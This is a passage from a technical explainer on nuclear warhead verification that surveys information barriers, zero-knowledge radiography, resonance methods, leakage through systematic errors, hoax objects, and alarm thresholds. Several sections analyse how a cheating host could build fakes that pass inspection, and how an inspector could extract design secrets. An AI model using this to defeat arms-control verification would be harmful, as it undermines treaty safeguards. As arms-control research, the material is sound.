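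The limited power of the old computer is also an advantage, because it leaves little room to hide anything. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, and its data need less than another 1,500. Kütt and Glaser designed two additional cards, one to supply the detector with high voltage and one to digitise its pulses. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes at the rate expected one metre from a warhead, and sorts them into 12 energy bins. It then compares the counts M with the template T:

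χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

The reference item was a pair of small cobalt-60 sources, and the false item was the same pair with a weak caesium-137 source added. Kütt and Glaser measured each item 150 times, and a threshold of 100 separated the two groups completely. They chose this threshold arbitrarily. In a real inspection, the parties would have to set it to allow for differences between genuine warheads.

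The experiment shows that a 1-MHz processor is fast enough. It is weaker evidence that the equipment can be trusted, since nobody tried to cheat. The new cards contain commercial parts, including a converter chip, and the history of the 6502 doesn't assure the inspector that those parts are safe. A host could also put a modern chip inside an old casing. Kütt and Glaser propose to check for this by confirming the age of the parts directly or by using high-resolution X-ray microscopy, which is much more practical for features 8 micrometres wide than for features of 50 nanometres. They are also considering punched cards for storing the secret template.

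### Calculating on encrypted measurements

Another approach uses cryptography so that the processor never has the readable data. Some encryption schemes let a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. A neural network, a program that learns from examples to sort its inputs into classes, could in principle classify an encrypted spectrum this way, and the parties would decrypt only the result. A zero-knowledge proof could also show the inspector that the computer had run the agreed network.

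Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 protocol from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines deep learning (neural networks with many layers) with an interactive zero-knowledge proof. They describe it as building on MIT's work on physical encryption.

Such methods would protect the calculation, but not the measurement that produces the spectrum. If a detector and a chip record the spectrum before encryption, the host has to trust that they don't leak it. The inspector has to trust that the encrypted numbers came from the item in front of her, because a fake would still pass if the proof were perfect but the data were invented. An encrypting foil avoids the host's problem. A neural network also has a disadvantage compared with the simple sum that Kütt and Glaser use. Both parties can calculate in advance how often χ² will exceed a threshold by chance, but they can only estimate a network's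 error rates from test examples, and a forger would look for objects unlike any of those examples.

### Five hundred parts and no software

The information barrier designed by Kowitt and colleagues has no processor. It works with a portable neutron resonance instrument and consists of about 500 separate components, such as resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors. The parts are about a centimetre in size, and most are common types. An inspector can X-ray any part, test it on a bench or cut it open.

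The circuit selects neutrons by their arrival time, and therefore by their energy.

1. When the neutron pulse ends, a capacitor begins to charge at a constant rate, so its voltage measures the time since the pulse.
2. Two comparators, circuits that switch when a voltage passes a set level, mark the start and end of an agreed time window.
3. An amplifier lets the detector's signal through only during the window. At all other times, a transistor diverts it to ground.
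4. A further circuit rejects pulses of the wrong height, most of which come from gamma rays.
5. A row of lamps shows the number of remaining pulses in binary, and the operator times the run with a stopwatch.

Signals from outside the window exist only in the amplifier, which has 15 components, so the host can concentrate its checks there. A separate encrypting foil disguises the counts that the circuit lets through.

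The team tested the barrier at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. A foil of uranium enriched to 91.7 percent uranium-235 represented the genuine item, and a plate of depleted uranium represented the fake. One window, from 54 to 58 microseconds, covered the uranium-235 resonance at 8.8 eV. The other, from 95 to 105 microseconds, covered energies where neither isotope has a resonance. The ratio of the first count rate to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 in the beam rises. Without the second window, a host could imitate the missing uranium-235 with any material that absorbs neutrons at all energies.

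| Day | Enriched uranium | Depleted uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | 0.372 ± 0.024 and 0.366 ± 0.017 | Not measured |
| 3 September (excluded) | 0.388 ± 0.014 and 0.390 ± 0.013 | 0.453 ± 0.019 |
| 4 September | 0.374 ± 0.010 | 0.482 ± 0.016 |

Kowitt and colleagues combined the three results for enriched uranium from 2 and 4 September and compared them with the result for depleted uranium:

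(0.482 − 0.372) / √(0.016² + 0.008²) ≈ 6

The team left out the data from 3 September because the neutron generator was unstable, with count rates varying by more than 15 percent for the same setup. In that day's data alone, the difference is only about 3 standard deviations. Correcting for the drift raises it to about 3.6, but to do this the team had to connect the kind of digital recorder that the barrier is meant to replace. The circuit measured its two windows one after the other, so a change in the generator's output between them altered the ratio. Measuring both at once would solve this, and the team plans to do so with analog parts.

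The two objects were also at opposite extremes of enrichment. If a fake lacked only half of the uranium-235, the ratio would change by at most about half as much, and the same counting time would detect that change at no more than about 3 standard deviations. The runs on enriched uranium already took about three hours in total.

Kowitt and colleagues list further limits. They tested neither plutonium nor a fake with the wrong shape, and more complicated objects may require different windows. They did not study how the settings drift over long periods. The parties have to set the windows with a digital oscilloscope, which they then disconnect. Someone could still substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping, and the paper doesn't specify how much testing would rule this out. It also doesn't specify how to authenticate the detector, its power supply, the cables and the neutron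 generator, and a host that wanted to fake a pass might well tamper with one of these instead of the circuit board.

The analog barrier is the easiest of these designs to inspect, but it is less flexible. The operators have to adjust or rebuild the circuit to measure another resonance, while an old Apple computer needs only a new program. Kowitt and colleagues point out that this programmability is also the old computer's weakness, because somebody has to authenticate the program.

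### Destroying all but two

Engel and Danagoulian propose a safeguard that would work with any of these instruments. The inspector supplies n supposedly identical copies. The host picks n − 2 of them at random and takes them apart to look for anything that might leak its secrets. The parties use the remaining two interchangeably in the inspection. If the host supplies the instruments instead, the inspector can do the same to look for anything that might fake a pass.

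Suppose that two of the copies are malicious. There are n(n − 1)/2 ways to choose the pair that survives, and only one of them spares both malicious copies, so the chance that neither is discovered is

p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

With ten copies, the formula gives 1 in 45, or 2.2 percent. Kowitt and colleagues repeat it as a bound on the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected.

A cheat who alters only one copy has a much better chance of success. That copy is one of the two survivors with probability 2/n, which is 20 percent for ten copies. If the parties choose one survivor at random for the measurement, the overall chance that they use the altered copy is 10 percent. To reduce the chance of survival to 2.2 percent, the parties would need about 90 copies. That many might be affordable for a circuit board made of common parts, but not for a neutron generator.

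The published bound therefore depends on the assumption that a cheat has to alter both surviving instruments. This is reasonable for a faked pass if both instruments measure every item and have to agree, because an unaltered instrument would contradict an altered one. It is much less reasonable for a leak, because a single instrument that secretly records the spectrum can display the same result as an unaltered one, and the host loses its secret the first time the parties use it. Engel and Danagoulian propose the scheme for instruments that the inspector supplies, where the risk to the host is a leak.

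The formula also assumes that taking a copy apart always reveals an alteration. Suppose the examiner recognizes only half of the altered copies taken apart. With ten copies, a single altered one goes undetected with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent, and two go undetected about 36 percent of the time. If the alteration is a change of dopants that no examiner can see, destroying more copies doesn't help.

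## What an inspector could still learn

A Princeton inspection should show the inspector only a flat field of random counts, provided that the host follows the protocol, the items are identical, the random scatter carries no information, and she gains nothing by combining many inspections. A real inspection would fall slightly short of each condition. The MIT methods have a different weakness, because their readings depend on the warhead and the host relies on a foil to make them ambiguous.

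### An honest host with a faulty warhead

The secrecy guarantee covers only a host that follows the protocol. Philippe and colleagues see this as a potential deterrent, because a host that cheats risks exposing its own design. In their example, a host presents a reference and 25 other items, one of them fake. The inspector assigns the 26 preloads at random, so the host has a 96 percent chance of being caught and revealing design information.

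How much it reveals depends on the fake. When a fake meets a preload made for a genuine item, the total at each position is

N_max + (N_fake − N_ref)

where N_fake and N_ref are the counts that the fake and the reference produce on their own. An empty container would give away the whole secret, like the empty cup in the marble game, but a careful copy leaves only small differences, so the deterrent is weakest against the best fakes.

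Deterrence also works only on hosts that are deciding whether to cheat. It doesn't help a host that presents a real warhead in which a component has slipped or technicians replaced a part years ago. The same formula applies with this warhead in place of the fake, so the inspector sees where it differs from the reference and by how much. She may also suspect fraud, and the host may have no way to clear itself without revealing more.

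To protect the host from accidents such as misalignment, Philippe and colleagues propose a commitment step in which the host examines the results in private before releasing them. But a host that can freely withhold bad results can also cheat more easily. With two items and no noise, a fake passes one round half the time. If the host may dismiss two failures as accidents, the chance of a pass within three attempts rises to 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5 percent. The parties would therefore have to limit how many results the host can withhold. Even a failure that the host releases is hard to interpret, because a host might fail a test on purpose to keep others uncertain about its arsenal, as Marleau and colleagues point out.

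### Errors that add up

The host calculates each preload from radiographs of its own warheads, and these images contain random errors. If it takes a new image for every preload, the variance of the final total is

N_max + N_ref

instead of N_max, so the scatter depends on the secret. Suppose N_max is 1,200, and a genuine item produces 400 bubbles behind thick metal and 900 behind thin metal. The variances are then 1,600 and 2,100. An inspector with about 500 results from each position could tell them apart at three standard deviations.

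If the host reuses a single image, its errors are the same in every inspection, and the inspector can find them by averaging. She learns little from one such error, but errors tend to be larger where the metal is thin, so a map of several hundred could show a rough outline. Philippe and colleagues note that the host can make this leakage as small as it likes. Averaging 100 images would cut the extra variance from 400–900 to 4–9. With their equipment, this would take about 67 hours of beam time for each angle and energy.

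More images don't remove an error that always goes the same way. If a tube is off by b bubbles in every inspection, the excess after m inspections is mb, while the random scatter is only √(m·N_max). The excess reaches three standard deviations when

m = 9·N_max / b²

Princeton's simplified preload calculation introduced errors of up to 2 percent. In a preload of 700 bubbles, a 2 percent error would be 14 bubbles and would become visible after about 55 inspections. The error probably varies with the size of the preload, so its pattern would partly follow the shape of the hidden object.

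*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, identifies two more errors of this kind. One is an incorrect neutron dose. If the beam delivers a fraction ε more than agreed, the total becomes N_max + ε·N_exp, which adds a faint copy of the warhead's image. In the extreme case, the beam never comes on and the tubes show the whole preload. Both sides monitor the beam, but if the agreed calibration is wrong by 1 percent, the same faint image appears in every measurement.

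The other is misalignment. If an item sits slightly to one side of its expected position, every internal boundary produces too many counts on one side and too few on the other. If the item is off by 1 percent of a tube's width, the count in a tube at a boundary where the expected count changes from 400 to 900 is wrong by about 5 bubbles. Detecting that error would take about 430 inspections, each of which could pass the agreed test.

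Higher counts make small diversions easier to detect, but they also make these leaks appear sooner. At an N_max of 32,000, which the Princeton group thought might be needed to detect small diversions, the same misalignment by the host produces an error of about 133 bubbles and becomes visible after 16 inspections.

Marleau and colleagues suggest that the host could let the inspector see the results but not keep them. They concede that this helps only somewhat, because most specialists consider showing her information the same as giving it to her. She also has to know the counts to apply the test, and she can memorize or write down a few hundred numbers.

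### Warheads that are not quite identical

Two genuine warheads of the same type will differ a little. The definition of statistical zero-knowledge allows for this, provided their inspection results are too similar to tell apart. But differences too small to detect in one inspection may become detectable over a hundred.

Suppose manufacturing differences make the number of neutrons that pass through a certain part vary by 3 percent from item to item. Where the average is 900 bubbles, this is a spread of 27, too small for any single item to stand out from the random scatter of 35. Over 100 items, however, the variance would be about 1,930 instead of 1,200, far more than chance could explain. The inspector would learn how precisely the host makes that part, although nobody cheated and every item passed.

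Ageing can have a similar effect. The slow decay of plutonium should barely show in a Princeton radiograph, but a crack or a shifted part might. The resonance methods respond to composition, but ten years of ageing did not show in Engel and Danagoulian's simulations, because americium would make up only about one part in 6,650 of the material in the beam, counting both the pit and the foil. As a precaution, a host could compare only warheads of similar age, but this would tell the inspector something about how old they are.

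### Reducing the result to one number

An inspector can learn less from a summary of the data than from the data itself. Peter Marleau, who developed CONFIDANTE, says in Sandia Lab News' *Overcoming the trust barrier in NW verification measurements* that a slight misalignment of the two objects could reveal outlines. The remedy is to reduce the data to a single number that shows whether the counts are consistent with chance. Nobody can work out the design from this number, even if an accident causes a genuine item to fail the test.

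A pass-or-fail result can reveal secret information if the inspector supplied the equipment. Philippe and colleagues consider a barrier that the inspector builds and the host operates inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals. A rigged barrier could test for something the host never agreed to reveal, such as whether the plutonium weighs more than 4 kilograms. It could also encode data in a sequence of passes and failures, and 20 items allow about a million different sequences. The host would therefore record the results, take the barrier apart, and release the results only once it was satisfied that the barrier had not been rigged.

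### Several lines, and extra plates

In the MIT gamma method, an inspector can't determine the item's thickness separately from the foil's using a single peak. Vavrek and colleagues warn that an inspector who used several peaks, with one equation for each and some simplifying approximations, might be able to solve for both.

A reading of 0.2, for example, could come from an item that lets through 40 percent of the photons and a foil that absorbs half of those, or from an item that lets through 25 percent and a foil that absorbs 80 percent of those. If a second line of the same isotope absorbs half as strongly in both objects, the two cases give different readings at that line. In the first case, the item lets through √0.4, or 63 percent, and the foil absorbs 1 − √0.5, or 29 percent, for a reading of 0.185. In the second case, the reading is 0.276. An inspector who measured the second line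 accurately would know which case is true.

The remedy is to put extra plates of warhead material in the beam, in amounts only the host knows. If the item has thickness D and the plates add ΔD, the surviving fraction at every line is

e^(−μ(D + ΔD))

The two thicknesses always appear as a sum, so no number of lines can separate them. The inspector can find only D + ΔD, an upper bound on D. Vavrek and colleagues add that the foil's thickness then no longer needs to be secret, so she could inspect the foil freely.

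The plates have to stay the same when the parties switch from the reference to the item. Across inspections, the safest rule is for the host to use different plates for each orientation of a warhead type, but always the same plates for a given orientation. If it used new random plates each time it measured the same type of warhead in the same orientation, the inspector could keep the lowest total she had found, which would move closer to D with every inspection. If it used the same plates for two orientations, she could subtract one total from the other and learn how much the warhead's thickness changes between them.

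Plates also absorb photons, which lengthens the measurement. To keep the signal strong, Vavrek and colleagues used no plates in their experiment, so it does not show how well this remedy works in practice.

They also leave open what an inspector could learn from the rest of the spectrum. Most of the photons belong to a smooth background beneath the peaks. Between 1 and 2 MeV, this background differed by 5 percent between the thicker uranium reference and its all-lead fake, and by 2 percent in the other comparisons made within a single day. They conclude that the background may carry little information about which elements are in the item, but call a thorough analysis a vital next step. Their fakes had almost the same mass per unit area as the references, so the comparisons could not show whether an inspector could learn the total amount of material from the background.

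Temperature is another possible clue in the neutron method. Plutonium warms itself by radioactive decay, and heat broadens its resonances. If the pit and the foil were at different temperatures, an inspector might be able to separate their contributions from the shape of the notches. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that the two would stay within 1 °C of each other. That difference would change the resonance widths by about 0.08 percent, too little for the instrument to detect. The host could also even out the temperatures with heating tape.

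Kowitt and colleagues see a general problem, since a spectrum contains so much data that it is hard to prove none of it is sensitive. Their analog barrier therefore shows the inspector only the counts from two energy windows. Vavrek and colleagues mention a similar idea for gamma rays, in which a digitiser would keep only one line per isotope. This would remove the background and the extra equations, but the host would again have to trust an electronic device with the full signal.

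### Rebuilding a sphere from single readings

An inspector limited to one line can still collect readings from many positions. Fichtlscherer and colleagues studied whether she could use them to reconstruct the object. They analysed the Single Pixel X-Ray Transform, the average over all rays in the beam. For a source at position r, it is

Kf(r) = ∫ e^(−Pf(r,ϑ)) dϑ

Here f is the density at each point of the object, and Pf(r,ϑ) is the total absorption along the ray leaving the source in direction ϑ. Dividing the integral by its value when no object is present gives a number between 0 and 1.

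Countless objects could produce the same single reading, but Fichtlscherer and colleagues cite an earlier mathematical proof that the complete set of readings, from every source position, identifies an object uniquely. Whether the geometry stays secret therefore depends on how many readings the inspector gets, how noisy they are and what the foil hides.

To reconstruct an object from a limited set, the team searched for the density f that minimises

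½ Σ (Kf(r) − g(r))² + α‖∇f‖₁

where g(r) is the noisy reading from position r. The first part measures how badly a candidate object fits the readings. The second penalises changes in density, which favours uniform layers with sharp edges, as in a warhead. The number α sets the balance between them. A computer alternates between improving the fit and smoothing the layers, over 5,000 to 8,700 rounds.

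The team tried this on a uniform ball, a two-layer ball and a three-layer ball, loosely based on published warhead models. For each ball, it simulated 1,030 readings with 1 percent noise. It reconstructed all three with some inaccuracy, which it attributes partly to dividing the space into a coarse grid of 20 × 20 × 20 cubes.

This is a warning about what is possible in principle, under conditions that favoured the inspector. All the readings were synthetic. The team assumed perfectly symmetric objects with known centres. Without symmetry, the grid has 8,000 unknown densities, far more than the 1,030 readings. The densities did not represent real materials. The noise was also lower than in the MIT experiment, where the stated differences imply an uncertainty of around 4 percent in each uranium total. Reducing that to 1 percent would take roughly 16 times as much data.

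The model also left out the encrypting foil. If the host used the same foil for every reading, the foil would multiply them all by roughly the same unknown factor, adding only one unknown. A new foil for each position would add 1,030 unknowns, and this particular reconstruction would no longer work.

No host would allow 1,030 readings of a single warhead. The readings would take 11 to 14 days of continuous measurement, at the 15 to 20 minutes per view that Vavrek and colleagues project for a thick uranium warhead. But warheads of the same type are nearly identical, so an inspector could combine readings from all of them. With three views of each, she would reach 1,030 after about 340 warheads.

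### More views catch more fakes and reveal more

Kemp and colleagues say their method can validate an object "to arbitrary precision" without revealing its structure or composition. But greater precision requires more data, which could also help an inspector reconstruct the object. If a fake matches the reference in all but one of 20 possible views, three different views chosen at random have a 15 percent chance of including the one that exposes it, and ten have a 50 percent chance. Each added view of a genuine warhead also gives the inspector another equation about its shape.

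The conflict between detecting fakes and keeping the design secret is sharpest for spheres. Rotating a fake sphere can't reveal that it is the wrong size, so the inspector has to move it relative to the source. The readings she takes this way are also the ones she would need to reconstruct a warhead's layers.

The same trade-off applies to measurement time. Engel and Danagoulian simulated pits of 3.4 and 6 kilograms behind foils adjusted to give the same total thickness, and the spectra were indistinguishable after five minutes. Five minutes was also enough to detect a pit whose outer radius was 2 millimetres too small. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 millimetres would take 400 times as much data. Their published secrecy comparisons used only the five-minute data, so they do not show whether the spectra would still be indistinguishable with that much more data.

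Extra views are less of a problem for the Princeton scheme, because an honest host should produce the same flat result at every angle. The host's concern is its own errors, since each new angle needs a new set of accurate preloads.

Using a new foil for each view restores much of the secrecy of the resonance methods. But a foil can only reduce the signal, so every reading sets a lower limit on the fraction of the radiation that got through the warhead. If the inspector measures the same view through many different foils, she can keep the highest reading, just as she could keep the lowest total for the plates. The host would therefore want a fixed list of views for each warhead type, each view with its own foil, and a limit on the total number of views taken across all warheads of that type. However, a forger who knew the list would know which views a fake has to match.

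## Fake objects built to pass the test

The inspector chooses her views at random to stop the host from building a fake for particular ones, so a fake has to match the reference in nearly every possible view. Designers of these methods argue that an object that matches the reference at every angle and energy must have the same design. In MIT's gamma method, as Fichtlscherer and colleagues describe it, the inspector assumes that the two objects are identical if their readings agree within a set tolerance at several random orientations.

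The rule is sound only if four premises hold:

- Any object that differs from the reference gives a different reading from at least one position.
- A few random views are likely to include such a position.
- The difference there is larger than the noise and the agreed tolerance.
- The readings depend on the isotopes as well as on the amount of material.

### Do the readings identify the object?

The first premise rests on the proof that a complete set of single-detector readings identifies an object, which is also a concern for the host's secrecy. Lai, Uhlmann and colleagues explain in *Single pixel X-ray Transform and Related Inverse Problems* (2021) that the proof relies on more absorption always producing a lower reading.

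Suppose two objects give the same reading from every source position. At each point in space, multiply the difference between the two readings by the difference between the two densities, and add up the results. The total is zero, because the readings never differ. Regrouping the same total by straight lines gives

Σ (e^(−P₁) − e^(−P₂)) · (P₁ − P₂) = 0

where P₁ and P₂ are the two objects' total absorption along a line. If P₁ is larger than P₂, then e^(−P₁) is smaller than e^(−P₂), so no term can be positive. The sum can therefore be zero only if P₁ equals P₂ on every line. The objects then cast the same shadow from every direction, and the mathematics behind medical CT scans guarantees that they are the same.

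This argument has a gap when applied to an inspection. Points outside both objects add nothing to the sum, because both densities are zero there. The proof therefore uses readings from source positions inside the warhead, while an inspector can only put her source outside it. Outside positions may still be enough, but that needs a separate proof.

Noise is a bigger problem, since two very different objects might give almost equal readings. Lai and colleagues proved that this can't happen for objects of low density whose density changes gradually, because the difference between the readings is at least a fixed fraction of the difference between the objects. Their proof doesn't cover warheads, which have layers of dense metal with sharp edges. Their computer reconstructions succeeded at low densities even with some noise, but could fail at high densities. They take this as a sign that the guarantee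 might not extend to dense objects. It doesn't prove that a deceptive object exists, since an algorithm can fail for other reasons.

The proof also treats absorption as a single number at each point, so it doesn't cover isotopes. Engel and Danagoulian say future research should show that no combination of other elements can reproduce the resonance pattern of uranium or plutonium.

### Four kinds of fake

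Researchers usually sort fakes by what is wrong with them. Vavrek and colleagues describe, as examples, an isotopic hoax that substitutes reactor-grade plutonium for weapon-grade plutonium and a geometric hoax that has the right isotopes in the right amounts, but in rough slabs instead of precisely made shells. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* uses the broader term compositional hoax, which also covers replacing one element with another.

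An isotopic hoax lets the host keep the weapon-grade material. With a geometric hoax, the host gives up as much plutonium as a real warhead contains but keeps a finished weapon, a trade that would mainly appeal to a state with plutonium to spare.

A host could also remove only part of the material from a genuine warhead. This would yield less material per warhead but would be harder to detect because the signal would change less. Finally, the host could present a radiation source that imitates a warhead's emissions, though this could fool only methods that rely on those emissions.

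### Substitutes that block neutrons equally well

The main objection to Princeton's radiography with 14 MeV neutrons is that, on its own, it can't distinguish weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes. According to Vavrek and colleagues, this is because the image doesn't depend on the isotopes or, in some cases, even on the element.

A fake that blocks as many neutrons as the reference along every line produces the same flat field of counts at every angle. It therefore fails only as often as a genuine item does, no matter how many rounds the inspector adds.

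The Princeton researchers accept that isotopes are harder to distinguish than shapes and elements. *Two-Color Neutron Detection for Zero-Knowledge Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Yan, 2015) proposes a second measurement with neutrons of around 100 keV. These neutrons can split plutonium-239 and uranium-235, which then emit new neutrons at energies above 1 MeV. A detector that ignores low-energy neutrons would count the new ones but not the beam. Slides by Glaser (2015) describe a beam tuned to cut off at about 300 keV, so a detector with a 500 keV threshold would record only neutrons from fission.

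A fake that passes one of the two measurements can fail the other. Depleted uranium blocks 14 MeV neutrons about as well as plutonium, but hardly any of it would fission in the slower beam. A larger piece of reactor-grade plutonium might produce as many fission neutrons as the weapon-grade original, but it would also block more of the 14 MeV beam.

Glaser and Yan simulated the source, the object and detectors with thresholds of 100 and 500 keV. They report preliminary results in which the arrangement distinguishes well between different materials. These results support the principle but don't establish how often the test would miss a particular fake. Reactor-grade plutonium would probably be the harder fake to detect, because much of it is still plutonium-239. Glaser, Philippe and d'Errico (2016), in *Zero-Knowledge Differential Isotopic Comparison of Special Nuclear Materials*, also addressed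 the problem of comparing isotopes without measuring anything secret.

Vavrek and colleagues raise a similar objection to CONFIDANTE, Sandia's rotating-mask instrument. Its designers have not shown that it can reject a neutron source with a shape and activity similar to the reference's. The instrument compares where neutrons come from and how many there are, but not which isotope emits them. In weapon-grade plutonium metal, most neutrons come from the small share of plutonium-240, so even a perfect match provides little direct evidence about the plutonium-239 that makes the object a weapon. The parties could add a measurement that identifies isotopes, but they would have to protect its data as well.

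### Why random orientations make shapes harder to fake

In one example, three boxes in a three-by-three square each hold a metal block that lets half the radiation through. The blocks lie along a diagonal in the reference object and in a different arrangement in the fake, but both objects have exactly one block in each row and column. From the front or the side, every ray crosses one block, so a single detector measures a transmission of 0.5 for both objects.

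If both squares are turned by 45 degrees, five rays cross the boxes diagonally. In the reference, one ray meets all three blocks and the other four meet none, which gives an average of 0.83. In the fake, one ray meets two blocks and another meets one, which gives an average of 0.75. The forger could rearrange the material to match this view as well, but each further view adds another condition that the fake must meet. In the resonance methods, each view adds one condition for every isotope the parties measure.

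For any fixed, finite set of views, some change to an object will be invisible in all of them. Mathematicians call such changes ghosts, and Kemp and colleagues cite earlier work on them. A host that doesn't know the views can't design a ghost to fit them. Vavrek and colleagues report that a successful geometric hoax rapidly becomes more complex as the number of views increases, and Engel and Danagoulian cite Kemp and colleagues as showing that two or three random angles are enough.

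The number of views needed depends on the fake. A fake that passes at half of all orientations has a 12.5 percent chance of passing at three random ones, while one that passes at 80 percent of orientations has a 51 percent chance. To detect spheres of the wrong size, the inspector still has to shift the objects as well as turn them.

### Simulated fakes

Kemp and colleagues tested their gamma method on a computer model of the Soviet warhead from the *Slava* experiment. According to MIT News, a pair of 21-second measurements detected a set of standard fakes with more than 99.9 percent probability. Danagoulian's slides about the work list the largest discrepancy for each of two fakes. It was 107 standard deviations when uranium-238 replaced the weapon-grade plutonium, and 14.6 when the replacement was fuel-grade plutonium, which contains more plutonium-240.

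Both differences are far above any likely threshold, but detecting the fuel-grade fake with the same confidence takes about 54 times as long, because the number of standard deviations grows with the square root of the measuring time. The 21-second figure comes from a simulation, and Vavrek and colleagues' later projections for thick warheads were much longer.

Kemp draws a stronger conclusion from the mathematics. He told MIT News that his team had defined all the theoretical objects that could fool the system, and had designed the protocol so that any that could still do so were harder to make than a real warhead. If so, a host that wanted to keep its arsenal would do better to build a new weapon in secret and surrender the old one, and no test of the old weapon could reveal the new one. But this depends on the tolerance, because a looser one lets more objects pass, and some of them may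 be easier to make.

Hecla and Danagoulian simulated replacing a weapon-grade pit, with 93 percent plutonium-239, with a reactor-grade one containing 40.8 percent. The pit and its mask together were 5 centimetres thick. With 20.7 million neutrons between 0 and 10 eV, sorted into 202 energy intervals, χ² was 67,177, compared with about 202 for a match. They calculate that 100,000 neutrons would be enough to reject the fake at five standard deviations. Scaling their result down to that many neutrons gives a χ² of about 525, which is consistent with the claim.

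A research reactor could supply 100,000 suitable neutrons in a fraction of a second, and a compact proton accelerator could complete the measurements in about 12 seconds. Real reactor-grade plutonium can be closer to weapon-grade. Engel and Danagoulian assume about 60 percent plutonium-239, which would require perhaps two or three times as many neutrons, still a small number. The simulation's weakness is its idealised detector, which leaves out the background and instability of a real instrument.

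Hecla and Danagoulian did not simulate a pit of the wrong shape. They expected any change in diameter or density to disturb the image, but acknowledged that one view can't rule out a different object with the same thickness along every ray. They suggested that three views at right angles, each with its own mask, might be enough for a nonspherical object, but left a rigorous proof to future work.

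### What nobody has tried on a real object

Laboratory tests have covered only some of these fakes. Princeton's cubes, MIT's lead sheets and the molybdenum and tungsten cylinders all involved different elements. Among the template comparisons, only Kowitt and colleagues swapped isotopes of the same element, comparing enriched uranium with depleted uranium. None of the teams has tested reactor-grade plutonium against a weapon-grade reference, and Sandia's test with plutonium dioxide changed only the orientation of one shell.

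Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested their analog instrument against a geometric hoax. They warn that small differences in how the two objects are positioned could increase errors. They suggest counting neutrons in several narrow windows across a single resonance instead of one wide window.

Measuring transmission at several energies could expose some geometric hoaxes without turning the object. At one energy, an object that lets through 90 percent of half the rays and 10 percent of the rest gives the same reading as a flat plate that lets through 50 percent everywhere. At an energy where absorption is half as strong, the first object lets through 63 percent on average and the plate 71 percent. Energy windows on the slope of a resonance therefore reveal differences that a measurement at one energy would miss.

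In a test with a 1-millimetre tungsten plate, 40 minutes of analog measurements agreed with a digital spectrum recorded over eight hours. So the circuit can follow the shape of a resonance, but the team did not use it to compare a reference with a fake. The measuring time increases roughly in proportion to the number of windows.

### Where to set the alarm

The parties must decide how large a difference counts as a failure. Vavrek and colleagues measure the difference in standard deviations. A positive value suggests that the item is missing some of an isotope, and a negative one that the host has added some. For a genuine item the result scatters around zero, and for a fake it scatters around some larger value δ. If the alarm sounds above a threshold k, the miss rate is

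β = Φ(k − δ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than z standard deviations. The false alarm rate α is 1 − Φ(k). The table uses δ = 4.6, the difference that Vavrek and colleagues measured for the fake with half its uranium.

| Threshold k | False alarms per 1,000 genuine items | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 27% |
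| 5 | 0.0003 | 66% |

A threshold of 3 seems a reasonable compromise in this example, but it is much less effective against smaller diversions. If the host replaced only a quarter of the uranium, δ would be roughly 2.3 and the inspector would miss the fake 76 percent of the time. Repeating the comparison also raises the chance of a false alarm. At a threshold of 3, about 2.7 percent of genuine items will fail at least one of 20 independent comparisons.

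Longer measurements reduce both kinds of error. Four times as much data would double δ from 4.6 to 9.2, and even a threshold of 5 would then miss only about one fake in 75,000. But longer measurements also make harmless differences between genuine warheads detectable, so the parties need a tolerance for these as well. Engel and Danagoulian's modelling suggests that pits that differ by less than 1 millimetre should not cause a false alarm in their method, so a fake with an error that small would probably pass too.

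The host has an advantage in negotiating this tolerance, because it knows how much its warheads vary and the inspector doesn't. It can ask for a wide margin and say the reasons are secret. Kowitt and colleagues propose fixing the threshold, the energy windows and the measuring time in the treaty. This prevents either side from changing the rules after seeing a result, but the inspector still doesn't know whether the margin is wider than it needs to be.

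### Swapping the item after it has passed

A host may find it easier to pass the test with a real warhead and swap in a fake afterwards than to build a fake that passes. Better measurement cannot prevent this. If the inspector is 99.9 percent sure of the measurement but only 95 percent sure that nobody has since opened the container, she can be only about 95 percent sure that the host destroyed a real warhead.

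When a method measures bare pits, the host could also swap in a fake before the test, while taking the warhead apart. Hecla and Danagoulian propose curtaining off an area in the middle of a hall, so that the inspectors can't watch the work but can check that nothing enters or leaves. The host puts the pit in a marked box and the other parts in an unmarked one. The inspectors then enter and check the unmarked box with a Geiger counter. If they find no radioactivity, they conclude that the pit is in the marked box.

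This check assumes that all the radioactive material is in the pit. The *Slava* warhead's spectrum contained lines from both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. A weapon with uranium parts outside the pit would set off the counter even if the host were honest. Shielding inside the unmarked box could also hide a pit from a Geiger counter, so inspectors would need another way to rule this out.

After the test, the parties would rely on seals and joint custody until the host has destroyed the item. Engel and Danagoulian list electrical and mechanical seals, and tags containing reflective particles. The particles settle in a random pattern that the inspector can photograph and compare later, and a host that broke the tag could not reproduce the pattern. American and European laboratories have used such seals in exercises. The inspector could also repeat the comparison on randomly chosen containers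 just before destruction. This would catch some swaps but take more measuring time and, in the Princeton protocol, require new preloads.

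## How the reference warhead is known to be genuine

Random views, repeated rounds and tight thresholds help the inspector catch an item that differs from the reference, but they don't help if both are fakes of the same design. Princeton's limit on a cheating host's chances assumes a genuine reference, so it doesn't apply in that case. If all the items, including the reference, are identical fakes and the host makes every preload to suit them, the inspector can't find a mismatched pair. The fakes pass each comparison with probability 1 − α, where α is the false alarm rate, just as genuine warheads would. If α is 5 percent, she would see about five failures in a hundred rounds whether the host was honest or cheating. The resonance methods have the same weakness, since two identical fakes give the same reading behind any foil.

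Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that every template measurement depends on an authentic template. They say that how to establish a template's authenticity is an open question, because a complete answer would require classified knowledge of the chain of custody for a country's stockpile. The host has that knowledge and the inspector doesn't, so she must either take the host's word or find evidence that doesn't depend on it.

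American weapon laboratories wrote the *Interim Technical Report on Radiation Signatures for Monitoring Nuclear-Warhead Dismantlement* soon after the American and Russian presidents met in Helsinki in 1997. The report assumes that someone has already vetted the objects as nuclear weapons, and calls this vetting difficult, important and beyond its scope. In 2026, Kowitt and colleagues still left the details to treaty negotiators.

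### The argument from deployed missiles

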